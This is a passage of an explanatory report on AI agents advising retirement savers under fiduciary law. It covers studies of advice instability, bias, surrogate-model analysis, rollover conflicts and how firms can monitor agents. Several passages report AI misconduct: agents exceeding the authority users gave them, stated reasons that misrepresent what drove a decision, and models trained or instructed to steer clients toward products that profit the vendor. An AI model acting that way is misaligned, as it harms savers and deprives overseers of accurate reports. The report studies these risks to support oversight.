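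Under the SEC's interpretation, forming a reasonable belief that advice is in a client's best interest involves considering both the client's ability and willingness to bear an investment's risks. Advisers commonly limit risk to the lower of the two. An adviser that looks only at willingness would put the 63-year-old in 90% stocks on the basis of a signed questionnaire.

### Which facts move the portfolio

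Ross and Lo tested whether language models use a client's whole profile. They invented 1,000 clients aged 25 to 75, with incomes from $15,000 to $920,000 and varying debts, dependants, investment experience, time horizons and stated risk tolerance. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads clients across the range of each trait and keeps the traits almost uncorrelated. An older client was no more likely to be rich than a younger one, so the researchers could trace a difference in advice to a particular trait.

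The researchers gave every profile to four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. Each model chose from a menu of 20 products, ranging from savings accounts and Treasury bonds to target-date funds and cryptocurrency. It had to allocate percentages that added up to 100 and explain its choices.

Ross and Lo then trained a simpler statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict each AI model's allocations from the client's traits. If the surrogate predicts well, its weights indicate which traits drive the advice. The researchers scaled the weights into shares (s) that add up to 1, and calculated feature concentration (FC) by squaring the shares and adding them:

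FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Suppose the stock allocation depends on four traits. If each has a share of 0.25, FC is 4 × 0.0625, or 0.25, the lowest possible value with four traits. If risk tolerance has a share of 0.85 and the other three have 0.05 each, FC is 0.7225 + 0.0075, or 0.73. An FC of 1 means that a single trait determines the allocation. FC means little if the surrogate predicts badly, so Ross and Lo also report the surrogate's accuracy.

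For GPT-4o's stock allocations, FC was 0.78 and the surrogate explained 88% of the variation. Stated risk tolerance had a share of 0.882, and the square of that share makes up nearly all of the FC. Across the models, Ross and Lo report that stated risk tolerance had 57% to 88% of the weight. Their appendix gives a slightly wider range for stocks, from 53.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 88.2% for GPT-4o. Income hardly mattered, and age and time horizon mattered much less than risk tolerance, though GPT-5.4 spread its weight more evenly than the other models. Ross and Lo call this pattern "heuristic collapse", meaning that a decision that should depend on many factors comes to depend on one or two.

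Some allocations depended mainly on factors other than risk tolerance. The allocation to tax-advantaged accounts depended mostly on whether the client had an education goal, which makes sense because the menu included a college savings plan. GPT-5.4's allocation to cash depended most on the client's liquid assets.

Requiring the models to search the web had mixed effects. All four produced more diversified portfolios. The concentration measure fell by 65% for GPT-4o's cash allocations, but the weight on risk tolerance in GPT-5.4 Mini's stock allocations rose from 53.5% to 62.5%. The paper is inconsistent about GPT-4o's stock allocations. The text reports a 16% rise in concentration, but the appendix shows the weight on risk tolerance falling from 88.2% to 80.8%, which would lower concentration.

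Search also made the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from one client to the next. Yet two AI judges generally preferred the full GPT-5.4's explanations when it had searched, because the explanations cited current rates and more of the client's details. A compliance officer reading those files one at a time would see better-reasoned advice without being able to tell that the portfolios were converging. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a SAFE working paper, similarly found that across 21 countries, models' explanations referred to local conditions but their advice was nearly the same. Those models also failed to account for a household's assets and debts when the prompt stated them.

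### Is it wrong to rely on risk tolerance?

Some researchers see the same pattern as a strength. In *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023) concluded that GPT-4 could give suitable advice that reflected both risk tolerance and risk capacity, although its portfolios responded little to the investment horizon. Fieberg and co-authors later tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles. Ross and Lo report that the team again found that stated risk tolerance drove the advice, and considered this broadly appropriate.

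Portfolio theory gives some support to choosing a client's portfolio by risk tolerance alone. In the simplest textbook model, investors who face the same market should hold different amounts of stock only because they differ in their aversion to risk. But the model leaves out the salary an investor could lose, the mortgage and the retirement date, all of which suitability rules require advisers to ask about.

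The concentration measure has limits too. Ross and Lo had no human advisers complete the same task, so nobody knows what score a good one would get. The weights also depend on the invented population, in which all four levels of risk tolerance were about equally common. A fact that rarely matters but is decisive when it does, such as needing the whole account next year to buy a house, could get a small weight even from an adviser that always handled it correctly. The results are good evidence that the models underuse income and time horizon, but they don't establish how much weight risk tolerance should have.

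There is a more practical objection to relying on it so heavily, which is that people don't give the same answer twice.

### The same client, asked again

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, October 2026) used a Federal Reserve survey that interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009. The survey asked both times how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers from "substantial" risk down to none. Among 3,712 households in which the same person replied both times, 41% chose a different answer in 2009.

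The researchers drew 800 of these households and described each one to seven current models, giving its age, education, income, wealth and financial assets as they stood in 2007. They asked what percentage of the financial assets should be in stocks. Then they asked again, replacing only the 2007 risk answer with the 2009 one. To check how much the models' answers varied at random, they also repeated identical prompts for the first 200 households.

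| Model | Change in stock share when the client's answer changed (points) | Change when the prompt was identical (points) | Change per answer level (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 19.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.4 | 2.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.2 | 1.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.7 | 1.5 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.1 | 0.6 | 28.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.9 | 1.7 | 28.0 |
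| Mistral Large 4 | 34.3 | 4.2 | 27.8 |

When the answer changed, the recommended stock share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The average across all 800 households, including those that got the same answer twice, was 10 to 16 points. For a saver with $200,000, a 30-point change moves $60,000 between stocks and safer assets. If stocks then fell by 40%, the higher stock share would add $24,000 to the saver's stock losses.

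The financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people had probably changed their minds for good reason. Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 171 people from a study in Basel and Berlin. These people had rated their willingness to take risk from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. The advice still moved by 11 to 18 points on average.

Telling a model that it is a fiduciary didn't help, so a firm can't meet the duty by writing it into the prompt. The researchers rewrote the prompt for 100 of the households to require the model to act in the client's best interest. The average movement ranged from 13.4 to 19.2 points across the models, compared with 11.8 to 18.2 under the original wording.

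In another test, the researchers used 100 households from a 2022 survey and varied each household's answer across the full 0-to-10 scale. At 10, the models recommended about 85% in stocks for clients under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 and over, so capacity did limit the advice for the most willing clients. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100, whatever their age or wealth. A young worker who sincerely wants to avoid all risk is entitled to do so, but a careful adviser would first check that he understood how inflation could erode his savings over 35 years.

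This instability affects younger savers most. In the main test, the average movement was 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger households changed their answers more often, and the models reacted more strongly to each change.

### How far should the advice move?

Some movement is right, because an answer about risk does carry information. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues borrow from classical test theory, the statistics of exams and psychological tests. They treat each answer as the client's true attitude plus random noise, and calculate the fraction of a change in the answer that an adviser should believe:

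λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, estimated from the correlation between people's first and second answers, which was 0.47. R² is the share of the variation in answers that the adviser could predict from the client's age, education, income and wealth, which was 0.21. Subtracting R² from ρ leaves 0.26, the share that reflects real attitude and that the adviser doesn't know from those facts. Dividing this by 1 − 0.21 = 0.79, the share of the variation that the adviser cannot predict from those facts, gives about 0.33.

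When a client's answer moves by one level, the adviser's best estimate of the client's attitude should move by about a third of a level. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its recommended stock share by about 27 percentage points per level, but by this calculation the change should have been about 9 points.

This assumes that the model would move by 27 points if it knew the client's true attitude, which nobody can check directly. If the model already discounts the answer because people are inconsistent, cutting the response to a third would discount it twice. To test for this, Bakshi and colleagues told the models that answers to the question were very reliable. Five of the seven responded about as strongly as before. The two Claude models responded more strongly, which suggests that they had been discounting the answer a little. After allowing for this, the movements were still 2.4 to 3.3 times as large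 as the formula would justify.

The result also depends on ρ. If part of the change between 2007 and 2009 was real, the answers have a reliability above 0.47. If ρ is 0.57, as in Basel and Berlin, λ rises to 0.46 and the 27 points should shrink to about 12. If ρ is 0.8, which is higher than the researchers have seen for any single question of this kind, the 27 points should shrink to about 20. Claude Sonnet 5.5 would then no longer be clearly overreacting, but the other six would. The formula takes as given each model's own view of how attitude should affect a portfolio, so it can be used to detect overreaction but not to determine which portfolio is right.

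### Warning the model or asking the client

Bakshi and colleagues added a line to the prompt warning that people often change their answer. This reduced the movement for most of the models, but it also raised the average recommended share in stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk. The models were pulling everyone towards a middling portfolio. That might be a correction if a client had ticked the wrong box, but if the client meant the answer, the adviser would be overriding a clear instruction.

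The researchers also gave the models the Basel and Berlin participants' answers to three more questions, about how likely they were to make particular investments. Most models' advice then changed less in absolute terms, but it also differed less between clients, so its stability relative to personalisation did not clearly improve.

Asking the client about a changed answer worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 households, the model could see the client's earlier answer and a new one that was one level away. When the adviser didn't ask about the change, the advice moved by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser asked and the client said the new answer was a mistake, the advice moved by only 1.9 points. When the client said the change was deliberate, the advice moved slightly further than it did when the adviser didn't ask.

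This was a best case because the researchers wrote both the question and the replies, whereas real clients can be vague. An agent would also have to notice the discrepancy, which it can do only if the firm stores earlier answers and gives them to the agent. The result still supports the SEC staff's 2017 suggestion about contradictory answers. It also suggests that a firm's cheapest improvement may be a rule in ordinary code that makes the agent question the client whenever a new answer differs from the one on file. The same method of asking twice could become a routine compliance test.

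### Differences the client's circumstances don't explain

Bakshi and colleagues found that repeating an identical prompt made little difference. Choukhmane and colleagues found more randomness when they ran each saver's message through GPT-5.2 five times and used a second model to convert the written advice into percentages. The recommended stock share typically varied with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, and the conversion accounted for only a small part of that. The results probably differ because Bakshi and colleagues provided a tidy profile and asked for one number, while Choukhmane and colleagues sent loosely written messages and got back prose. Customers of a conversational agent are likely to write messages like those in the Choukhmane study.

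The same researchers tested whether a saver's sex affects the advice. They took messages that did not reveal the saver's sex and randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman". The female label lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by about half a percentage point in a single round of advice. Differences in what men and women wrote had a larger effect, about one percentage point. Explicit racial labels made essentially no difference.

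A half-point difference is much smaller than a 30-point swing, but it is harder to defend because the facts in the message were identical. Small differences also add up over a career. In a simulation using the original messages, savers who followed advice written for women had $60,000 (about 4%) less at age 60 than those who followed advice written for men, mostly because the advice for women was to hold less stock.

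Details that have nothing to do with the client can also affect an AI agent's advice. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* describes an experiment in which cues with no bearing on an investment's payoff changed the models' recommendations. Reasonable advisers can differ on whether a client should hold 60% or 65% in stocks, but an adviser's view is much harder to call reasonable if it depends on an irrelevant phrase in the client's message.

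### How human advisers compare

Human advisers also tailor advice poorly. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Foerster and co-authors, which found that advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) asked professional advisers and ordinary people how much of a portfolio investors described in short sketches should hold in risky assets. Both groups responded to the investor's characteristics broadly as theory recommends, and the professionals tended to respond more. But the advisers' own characteristics and portfolios also influenced the recommendations.

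In 2026 the same four researchers, Bakshi and colleagues, compared human advisers with a language model and found that the model responded about three times as strongly to clients' stated risk tolerance. That could mean that the model takes better account of what clients say, or that human advisers sensibly discount what clients say about risk. Clients often change their answers, so the second explanation deserves some weight, but advisers who ignore clients out of habit would produce the same pattern.

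King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a comparison of 190 professional advisers with nine language models. All of them assigned each of the same ten fictional wealthy clients to one of seven portfolios. The advisers tended to project their own preferences onto clients, particularly when recommending riskier portfolios. Most of the AI set-ups grouped clients into more cautious portfolios and responded less to differences in clients' circumstances. Some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of the advisers' recommendations.

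These findings are compatible, because a model can react strongly to what a client says about risk but weakly to the rest of the client's situation, as Ross and Lo found. Cautious advice isn't necessarily suitable. King's Business School estimated that £100,000 invested for 20 years would grow to about £189,100 under the most cautious AI set-up and £230,700 under the average human recommendation. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to about £190,300, eliminating almost all of the advantage.

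A firm couldn't defend a badly matched portfolio by pointing out that human advisers make bad matches too, because the duty of care requires the skill the role demands. The comparison with human advisers matters more for policy, because a saver who stops using an agent may turn to a mediocre human adviser or, more often, go without advice.

### From test results to a legal judgement

Under both statutes, the firm itself must hold the reasonable belief. If a language model sets the allocation, the firm's staff have no written scoring rule to check, so they must base their belief on tests of how the model behaves across many clients. The studies by Ross and Lo and by Bakshi and colleagues are tests of this kind. A firm that let an unmodified model choose portfolios without doing its own tests would now have difficulty calling its belief reasonable, because published research gives it specific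 grounds for doubt.

These findings fall short of proving that any particular firm has breached its duty. The researchers tested models alone, mostly with a single prompt. If a firm used a conventional formula to set the mix of stocks and bonds, the model's sensitivity to one answer would matter much less. A regulator would examine the whole arrangement and the client's file.

None of the studies tracked outcomes for real clients. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated lifetimes in which people followed the advice exactly, and King's Business School projected returns for fictional investors. The SEC can act against careless advice without proving that a client lost money, so the lack of outcome data is a smaller problem for it than for a saver who sues to recover a loss. The studies also don't show whether a better match on paper keeps people invested. To find out, researchers would have to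 track savers who had taken an agent's advice and record who sold during a real market fall.

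## The duty of care: choosing, trading and monitoring over time

Once an adviser has settled on a mix of stocks and bonds, someone has to choose the funds, place the trades and keep checking both for perhaps 30 years. Courts judge this work by how the fiduciary went about it, not by the returns. Snell & Wilmer's *More is Not Always Better* quotes ERISA's standard, which measures prudence "under the circumstances then prevailing". A fund's later collapse or boom therefore doesn't show whether choosing it was careless.

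### What a prudent process contains

Suppose two plan committees put the same stock fund on their menus and it falls by 30%. The first committee had compared the fund's fees and record with those of four similar funds, written down its reasons for choosing it and scheduled quarterly reviews. The second chose it because a salesman recommended it. Only the second committee has breached its duty, though it may owe nothing if a careful committee would have picked the same fund.

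In March 2026, DOL proposed a rule that lists what fiduciaries should investigate when they add private assets to a 401(k) menu. The rule would protect them if they satisfy six factors: performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, benchmarks and complexity. The final version reached the White House for review on 5 November, according to HedgeCo.Net's *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026), but DOL has not released the text, so the factors may have changed.

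Savers who sue rarely have the committee's minutes at the start, so they often cite poor returns as evidence that the committee was careless. In October 2026 the Supreme Court heard such a case, brought by former Intel workers over underperforming 401(k) funds. Several justices seemed to favour requiring a meaningful comparison in such claims, according to Law360's *Justices Seem To Support End To Intel 401(k) Fund Suit*. A saver whose agent had assembled a portfolio for them alone would find that requirement difficult to meet, because there may be no obvious fund to compare the portfolio with. The best evidence would then be the agent's log, which the firm would hold.

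### The duty to keep monitoring

Edison's 401(k) plan added three mutual funds in 1999 and three more in 2002, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Supreme Court Confirms that Plan Fiduciaries have a "Continuing Duty"*. Workers sued in 2007, arguing that the plan had bought expensive retail shares when cheaper institutional shares of the same funds were available. ERISA generally allows six years to sue, and an appeals court ruled that the claim over the 1999 funds was too late. It reasoned that only a significant change in circumstances would have required a new review, according to Bricker Graydon's *No Surprises in Tibble v. Edison*.

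In *Tibble v. Edison* (2015), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a fiduciary normally has a continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones, and that workers may sue within six years of a failure to do so.

*Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022) concerned retirement plans that offered hundreds of funds. The appeals court had reasoned that workers who disliked the expensive funds could choose low-cost ones. The Supreme Court disagreed by 8 votes to 0. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Clarifies ERISA Fiduciary's Duty of Prudence* explains that even when workers make the final choice, fiduciaries must evaluate for themselves which funds belong on the menu and remove imprudent ones within a reasonable time. By the same reasoning, a worker's approval probably doesn't make an agent's careless proposal prudent.

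When a fiduciary uses an agent, both the investments and the agent need monitoring. The agent can check the investments every day for higher fees, a new fund manager or drift from the target mix, while a committee may meet only four times a year. But a person still has to monitor the agent, because an agent with the wrong retirement date on file will check the account every day against the wrong target.

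### Advice over five simulated years

Most tests of AI advice stop once the model has answered. *ShiJianBench* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed what simulated investors did next. In each investor, one language-model component prioritised avoiding losses, another chasing gains and a third following other people, and a fourth made the final decision. The researchers tuned this simulator to match the overall behaviour of 7,199 real users.

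One study simulated 27 types of investor, combining three levels each of risk profile, financial literacy and wealth. The simulations used the actual price history of about 2,000 Chinese mutual funds from February 2021 to January 2026. Each investor faced the same market with and without an adviser, so the researchers could attribute differences in returns and risk to the advice. A separate model graded the advice for accuracy and personalisation.

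| Adviser | Investor outcomes (score) | Quality of the advice (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral information only | 61.0 | 15.4 |
| Fixed rules applied to the client's profile | 64.9 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 64.1 | 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.1 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Fin-R1 (trained for finance) | 58.7 | 51.0 |
| FinGPT-MT (trained for finance) | 58.9 | 41.7 |

The three general models scored much higher for advice quality than the fixed rules did, but their investors did no better. Outcomes differed by less than one point, too little to show that the rules were superior. The two finance models did worse than neutral information. The paper ranks the general models first overall, but its total score also counts advice quality and business value to the platform.

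The test used simulated investors in one country and models that are no longer the latest. A fiduciary with a continuing duty has to notice problems without being asked. The test reveals little about this kind of monitoring, because the adviser responded only when an investor asked for help.

### Placing the trades

An adviser that picks the broker for a client's trades must seek best execution. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, this means trying to get the client the most value in the circumstances of each trade and periodically reviewing the results. The lowest commission is not enough if the price is poor. Brokers have a similar duty under a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises them.

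Best execution matters little for mutual funds in a 401(k) plan, because everyone who buys or sells a fund on a given day gets the same price. It matters more in an IRA, where an agent may trade exchange-traded funds throughout the day. Suppose an agent manages $200,000 in funds whose buying price is 0.2% above their selling price. Replacing the whole portfolio costs about $400, so doing it every month costs the client $4,800 a year, or 2.4% of the account, even if every order gets the best available price. A firm therefore has to review both whether the trades were worth making and how well the broker executed them.

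### Can a trustee delegate to software?

Trust law has a developed set of rules for delegating investment decisions. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law that most states have adopted, governs trustees. It does not directly govern 401(k) plans and rarely applies to IRAs. But courts draw on trust law when they interpret ERISA, and in *Tibble* the Supreme Court cited the Act in explaining the duty to monitor.

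Section 9 of the Act lets a trustee delegate investment decisions to an agent. The trustee must use reasonable care, skill and caution in selecting the agent, setting the scope of the delegation and periodically reviewing the agent's actions. In *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, Palkowski argues that this agent can probably be an AI system. The Act doesn't define "agent" or require one to be human, and Palkowski found no state law that rules out AI. Courts applying the Act have focused on how carefully the trustee delegated, as an Ohio appeals court did in *O'Neill v. O'Neill*.

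Under section 9, a trustee who delegated carefully is not liable for the agent's decisions, but the agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care, so beneficiaries can bring a claim against the agent instead. Software cannot owe a duty or pay damages. If a program counted as the agent, a careful trustee would be protected and the beneficiaries might have nobody to sue. Palkowski cites a Pennsylvania case that applied the trustee's protection, but also describes AI as a tool that leaves the trustee responsible. These two positions are hard to reconcile.

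It makes more sense to treat the company that operates the software as the agent, if it accepts the delegation. Otherwise the software is a tool, and the trustee remains responsible for what it does. ERISA's conditions for a section 3(38) investment manager lead to much the same result more explicitly. Either way, the three steps in section 9 are a useful guide to the care required of anyone who puts an agent in charge of retirement money.

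### Selecting a vendor

Palkowski suggests that careful selection of an AI system could include examining its past performance, data sources, methods, risk controls and conflicts of interest, along with the vendor's expertise and compliance. The less a trustee can find out about how the system reaches its decisions, the harder it is to show that the selection was careful.

Plan committees face the same problem. Foley & Lardner's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and 401(k) Plan Fiduciary Implications*, a law firm's guide from 2024, recommends that they:

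- add the evaluation of AI to the committee's charter
- question the plan's advisers about their use of AI and keep a record of the answers
- check contracts for terms that shift or disclaim liability for AI
- include questions about AI when seeking bids from a new recordkeeper, the company that runs the accounts

The firm expects lawsuits to depend less on whether a committee used AI than on whether it had a process for evaluating AI and followed it. It considers departing from a documented process worse than having none, so a committee should not promise monthly reviews of an agent unless it will carry them out. The guide also says that doing nothing may be the best option for some plans. That is harder to defend now that recordkeepers offer AI assistants directly to workers.

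Benefits lawyers quoted in 401kTV's *AI Is Changing Retirement Plans And Fiduciary Risk Is Evolving With It* give similar advice. Stephen Rosenberg of the Wagner Law Group adds that AI raises the expectation that fiduciaries will test the advice they receive. A committee could, for example, give the vendor profiles of 50 invented workers who resemble its own workforce and inspect the recommendations before signing, which would be much stronger evidence of care than a sales demonstration.

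Shaw (2026) reports in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few advisory firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI or on how vendors should handle cybersecurity.

### Limiting actions that are hard to undo

The second step, setting the scope, matters most for actions that cannot be corrected after a later review. Suppose a 45-year-old tells her agent to "take $30,000 out of bonds" because she wants the money moved into stocks. If the agent sells the wrong bond fund, she can usually buy it back and lose only the change in price and the trading costs. But if it withdraws $30,000 from her traditional IRA, she will normally owe income tax and an extra $3,000 unless she redeposits the money in time. She may be unable to do that if she has already made such a rollover within the past year, because only one is allowed per year.

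Because a rollover out of a 401(k) plan can be permanent, a careful adviser would compare the plan's fees, investments and legal protections with those of the IRA before recommending one, and would consider leaving the money in the plan. An agent that can start a transfer should be unable to finish it until someone has checked that comparison and the saver has confirmed the amount and destination. Ordinary code should enforce these requirements, rather than an instruction to the model.

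Rebalancing within set limits needs less protection, and requiring approval for every small trade could lead savers to approve everything without reading. In *Agentic AI tests client trust for RIAs as Schwab urges guardrails*, Burton (2026) reports that Lisa Salvi of the brokerage Charles Schwab argues for putting permissions and human review in place before agents handle client data.

### Reviewing an agent that changes

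An agent can change even if the firm does nothing, because a developer may update its underlying model. "Prudent today may not be prudent even in six months or a year," the benefits lawyer Melissa Ostrower told Bloomberg Law, according to 401kTV. In tests by Bakshi and colleagues, some models reacted much more strongly than others to the same change in a client's stated risk tolerance. Replacing one model with another could therefore alter portfolios even when nothing about the clients had changed.

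A firm can guard against this by keeping a fixed set of client profiles and running them through each new version before release. If the recommendations change, someone has to decide whether the new ones are better and record why. The vendor's contract should require notice of updates, or the firm may not know when to test. After *Tibble*, a fiduciary must also review the agent between updates, because fund fees and clients' circumstances change too.

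FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, has a new section on generative AI. The section mentions keeping logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version the firm used and when, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider how to monitor an AI agent's access to systems and data, where to have human oversight, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do.

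FINRA later published *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, in which Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, reports observations from conversations with member firms. Firms are beginning to explore six types of agent. One type generates trading strategies and executes the trades, and the others handle conversations, software development, fraud detection, trade surveillance and routine business processes. Ruppert warns that agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them, that people may struggle to trace decisions made over many steps, and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors.

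The observations create no new rules, but existing rules still apply. FINRA supervises brokers, not the plan committees or independent advisers who may also use agents. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* concludes that a broker's supervision and record-keeping obligations change materially once its AI can act as well as draft text. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority took a similar position in November 2026, reminding firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible when they use agents.

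### Can the agent's reasons serve as the record?

According to Baker Donelson's *FINRA's GenAI Playbook*, a broker whose agent acts without approval must be able to explain what the agent decided and why. The agent's stated reasons are useful as evidence only if they match what drove the decision. An agent could easily attach a page of reasons to every trade, so the file could look exemplary even if those reasons had not driven the trades.

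In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested this at the bank BNY. They gave language models 100 invented clients, each described by 18 facts such as age, financial goals and investible assets. For each client, the models had to choose the best of 13 human advisers and name, in order, the three facts that most influenced the choice. The researchers tested eight set-ups: three Claude models, one Gemini model and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort.

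They then measured each fact's influence by its necessity and sufficiency. For necessity, they changed only that fact to a very different value, asked the model again three times and calculated how often it chose a different adviser. If changing a client's age led to a different choice in two of the three trials, age had a necessity score of 0.67. For sufficiency, they kept that fact, replaced the other 17 with "unknown" and calculated how often the model chose the same adviser.

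If the stated reasons were accurate, the fact named first would usually have the highest score. The correlation between the stated order and the measured order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, averaged only 0.35 on both measures. In about 58% of responses, at least one fact the model did not name scored higher than the weakest fact it named. The strongest unnamed fact had an average necessity score of 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the fact named first, 0.58 for the second and 0.48 for the third.

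That comparison is somewhat harsh because it sets the strongest of 15 unnamed facts against individual named ones. With only three trials per fact, an unnamed fact would sometimes come out ahead by chance. Across all the clients, the facts that models named most often were generally the most influential, with a correlation of 0.90 for necessity. The explanations therefore describe a model's general habits fairly well but are less reliable about a single client, and a court would examine that client's file.

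GPT-5.4 left out a fact with a higher sufficiency score than one it named in 76% of responses without reasoning and 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The order of the named facts did not improve as steadily with more reasoning. Choosing a human adviser is a different task from choosing a fund, so the error rates could differ for investment decisions.

An agent's stated reasons can be part of the record of prudence, but the record also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. It should include the client data the agent had, the funds it compared and their fees, the model version, the orders it placed and the name of anyone who reviewed them. Human advisers may also write tidy justifications after the fact, but a firm can rerun an agent's decision with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a human's. If the agent's stated reason for choosing a cautious portfolio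 is that the client retires in two years, the firm can change the retirement date to 20 years away and see whether the portfolio changes.

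## The duty of loyalty: how a vendor's incentives reach the client's portfolio

An agent can follow a careful process and still put its operator's interests ahead of the client's. Suppose it compares twenty funds, records their fees and picks the cheapest suitable one, but the firm that operates it owns all twenty. The log would show a careful comparison even if a competitor sold a similar fund for a fraction of the price. The duty of loyalty exists for cases like this, and applying it starts with finding out how the firm makes its money.

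### Where the money comes from and where it gets in

Besides a visible fee, a firm can earn money that depends on what its clients' accounts hold or do.

| Source of revenue | How it can cost the client | Where it can enter an agent |
|---|---|---|
| In-house funds | Higher fees than a similar outside fund | Product menu, default portfolio |
| Interest on idle cash | The firm's bank earns more on the cash than it pays the client | Default share held in cash, menu of cash options |
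| Payment for order flow (a trading firm pays the broker for sending it orders) | Unnecessary trades, sometimes worse prices | Default rebalancing schedule, training that rewards activity |
| Referral fees and advertising | A costlier product gets recommended | Search results, instructions |
| Fees gained by a rollover | Higher fees and the loss of ERISA's protection | Instructions, training objective |
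| Resale of client data | Other companies use the client's finances to target or price their offers | Default privacy settings, details the agent sends with a search |

A vendor's conflict of interest can reach the portfolio through the investment menu and the default settings, even if it doesn't affect the model. If the default portfolio keeps 8% of a $200,000 account in cash, and the firm's own bank earns 4% on that $16,000 but pays the client 0.5%, the firm makes $560 a year from the default. The SEC has penalised Schwab over its robo-adviser's cash allocations. Payment for order flow depends on trading volume, so a broker that receives it earns more if its agent rebalances weekly rather than yearly.

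The deployer gives the model instructions before the client's first message. One line telling the agent to mention the firm's IRA where relevant is enough to introduce a conflict, and clients don't normally see it. A conflict in the training objective is harder to detect. If a developer rewards a model for completed rollovers, or for the time clients spend in the app, the model can learn to steer clients even though no instruction mentions money. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) describes both possibilities mathematically. An owner can train a biased model, or train an unbiased one and add the bias when it answers.

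Search results can expose an agent to other companies' incentives. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer et al., 2026) examined 101,363 openly accessible servers that provide tools for AI agents and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads collected were explicitly labeled "sponsored", and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination. The model receives any label as text and may leave it out of its answer. The census covered tools of all kinds, so it doesn't measure how often financial agents receive ads. The problem looks rare so far, but 173 advertising networks already target agents.

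The same searches can expose client data, because an agent includes details from the conversation in its requests. A company that learns that a 64-year-old has $500,000 to roll over could sell that fact to an IRA provider. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare such uses to a lawyer trading shares on a client's confidential information, which breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing.

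Competition limits some of this because, as Aryal and colleagues point out, an owner must satisfy users well enough to keep them. That works better for a shopper who can see the price than for a saver who loses three-quarters of a percent a year to a fee that never appears as a bill.

### What a rollover costs, and what it earns

Take a 42-year-old with $200,000 in a former employer's 401(k) plan, who will retire at 67 and makes no more contributions. The investments return 6% a year before fees. The final balance is:

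balance = $200,000 × (1 + 0.06 − fee)²⁵

In the 401(k) plan, which charges 0.10% a year, the account grows by 5.90% a year and reaches about $838,000. In an IRA that charges 0.85%, it grows by 5.15% a year and reaches about $702,000. The saver ends up with $136,000 (16%) less in the IRA, though the difference in the first year is only $1,500.

If the IRA provider takes its fee each year from the opening balance, it collects about $83,000 over the 25 years, and nothing if the money stays in the plan. The rollover could still be right for a saver whose old plan is expensive, or who needs advice worth the extra cost. But the provider gains from the rollover whether or not it is right for the saver, so a loyal agent has to be able to recommend leaving the money where it is.

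### Disclosure or prohibition

The Advisers Act lets a firm keep a conflict of interest if it discloses the conflict fully and fairly and the client gives informed consent, but the SEC's 2019 interpretation limits this. A firm that earns more from its own funds can't merely state that it "may" have a conflict. If a conflict is too complex to explain adequately to ordinary clients, the firm should eliminate it or reduce it until clients can understand it well enough to consent.

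Section 406 of ERISA forbids a fiduciary to deal with plan assets in its own interest, to act in a plan transaction for someone whose interests are adverse to the plan's, or to take personal payments from others in connection with such a transaction. It also bans many dealings between a plan and the companies that serve it. A worker's consent doesn't lift these bans. The firm needs an exemption, such as the one for necessary services at reasonable pay or the one for advice from computer models certified as unbiased. In *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025), the Supreme Court held that workers who sue over a banned dealing with a service provider don't have to rule out an exemption, because the defendants must prove that one applies.

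Suppose an agent has discretion over a client's account and picks the firm's own index fund at 0.85% when an equivalent outside fund costs 0.10%. In an ordinary advisory account, the firm must first disclose its interest and obtain the client's consent, and even then it would struggle to show that the choice was in the client's best interest. In a 401(k) plan, the firm has used its authority to increase its own pay, which section 406 forbids without an exemption, even if the worker knew about the conflict. The firm could avoid the problem by charging the same total fee whichever fund the agent chose.

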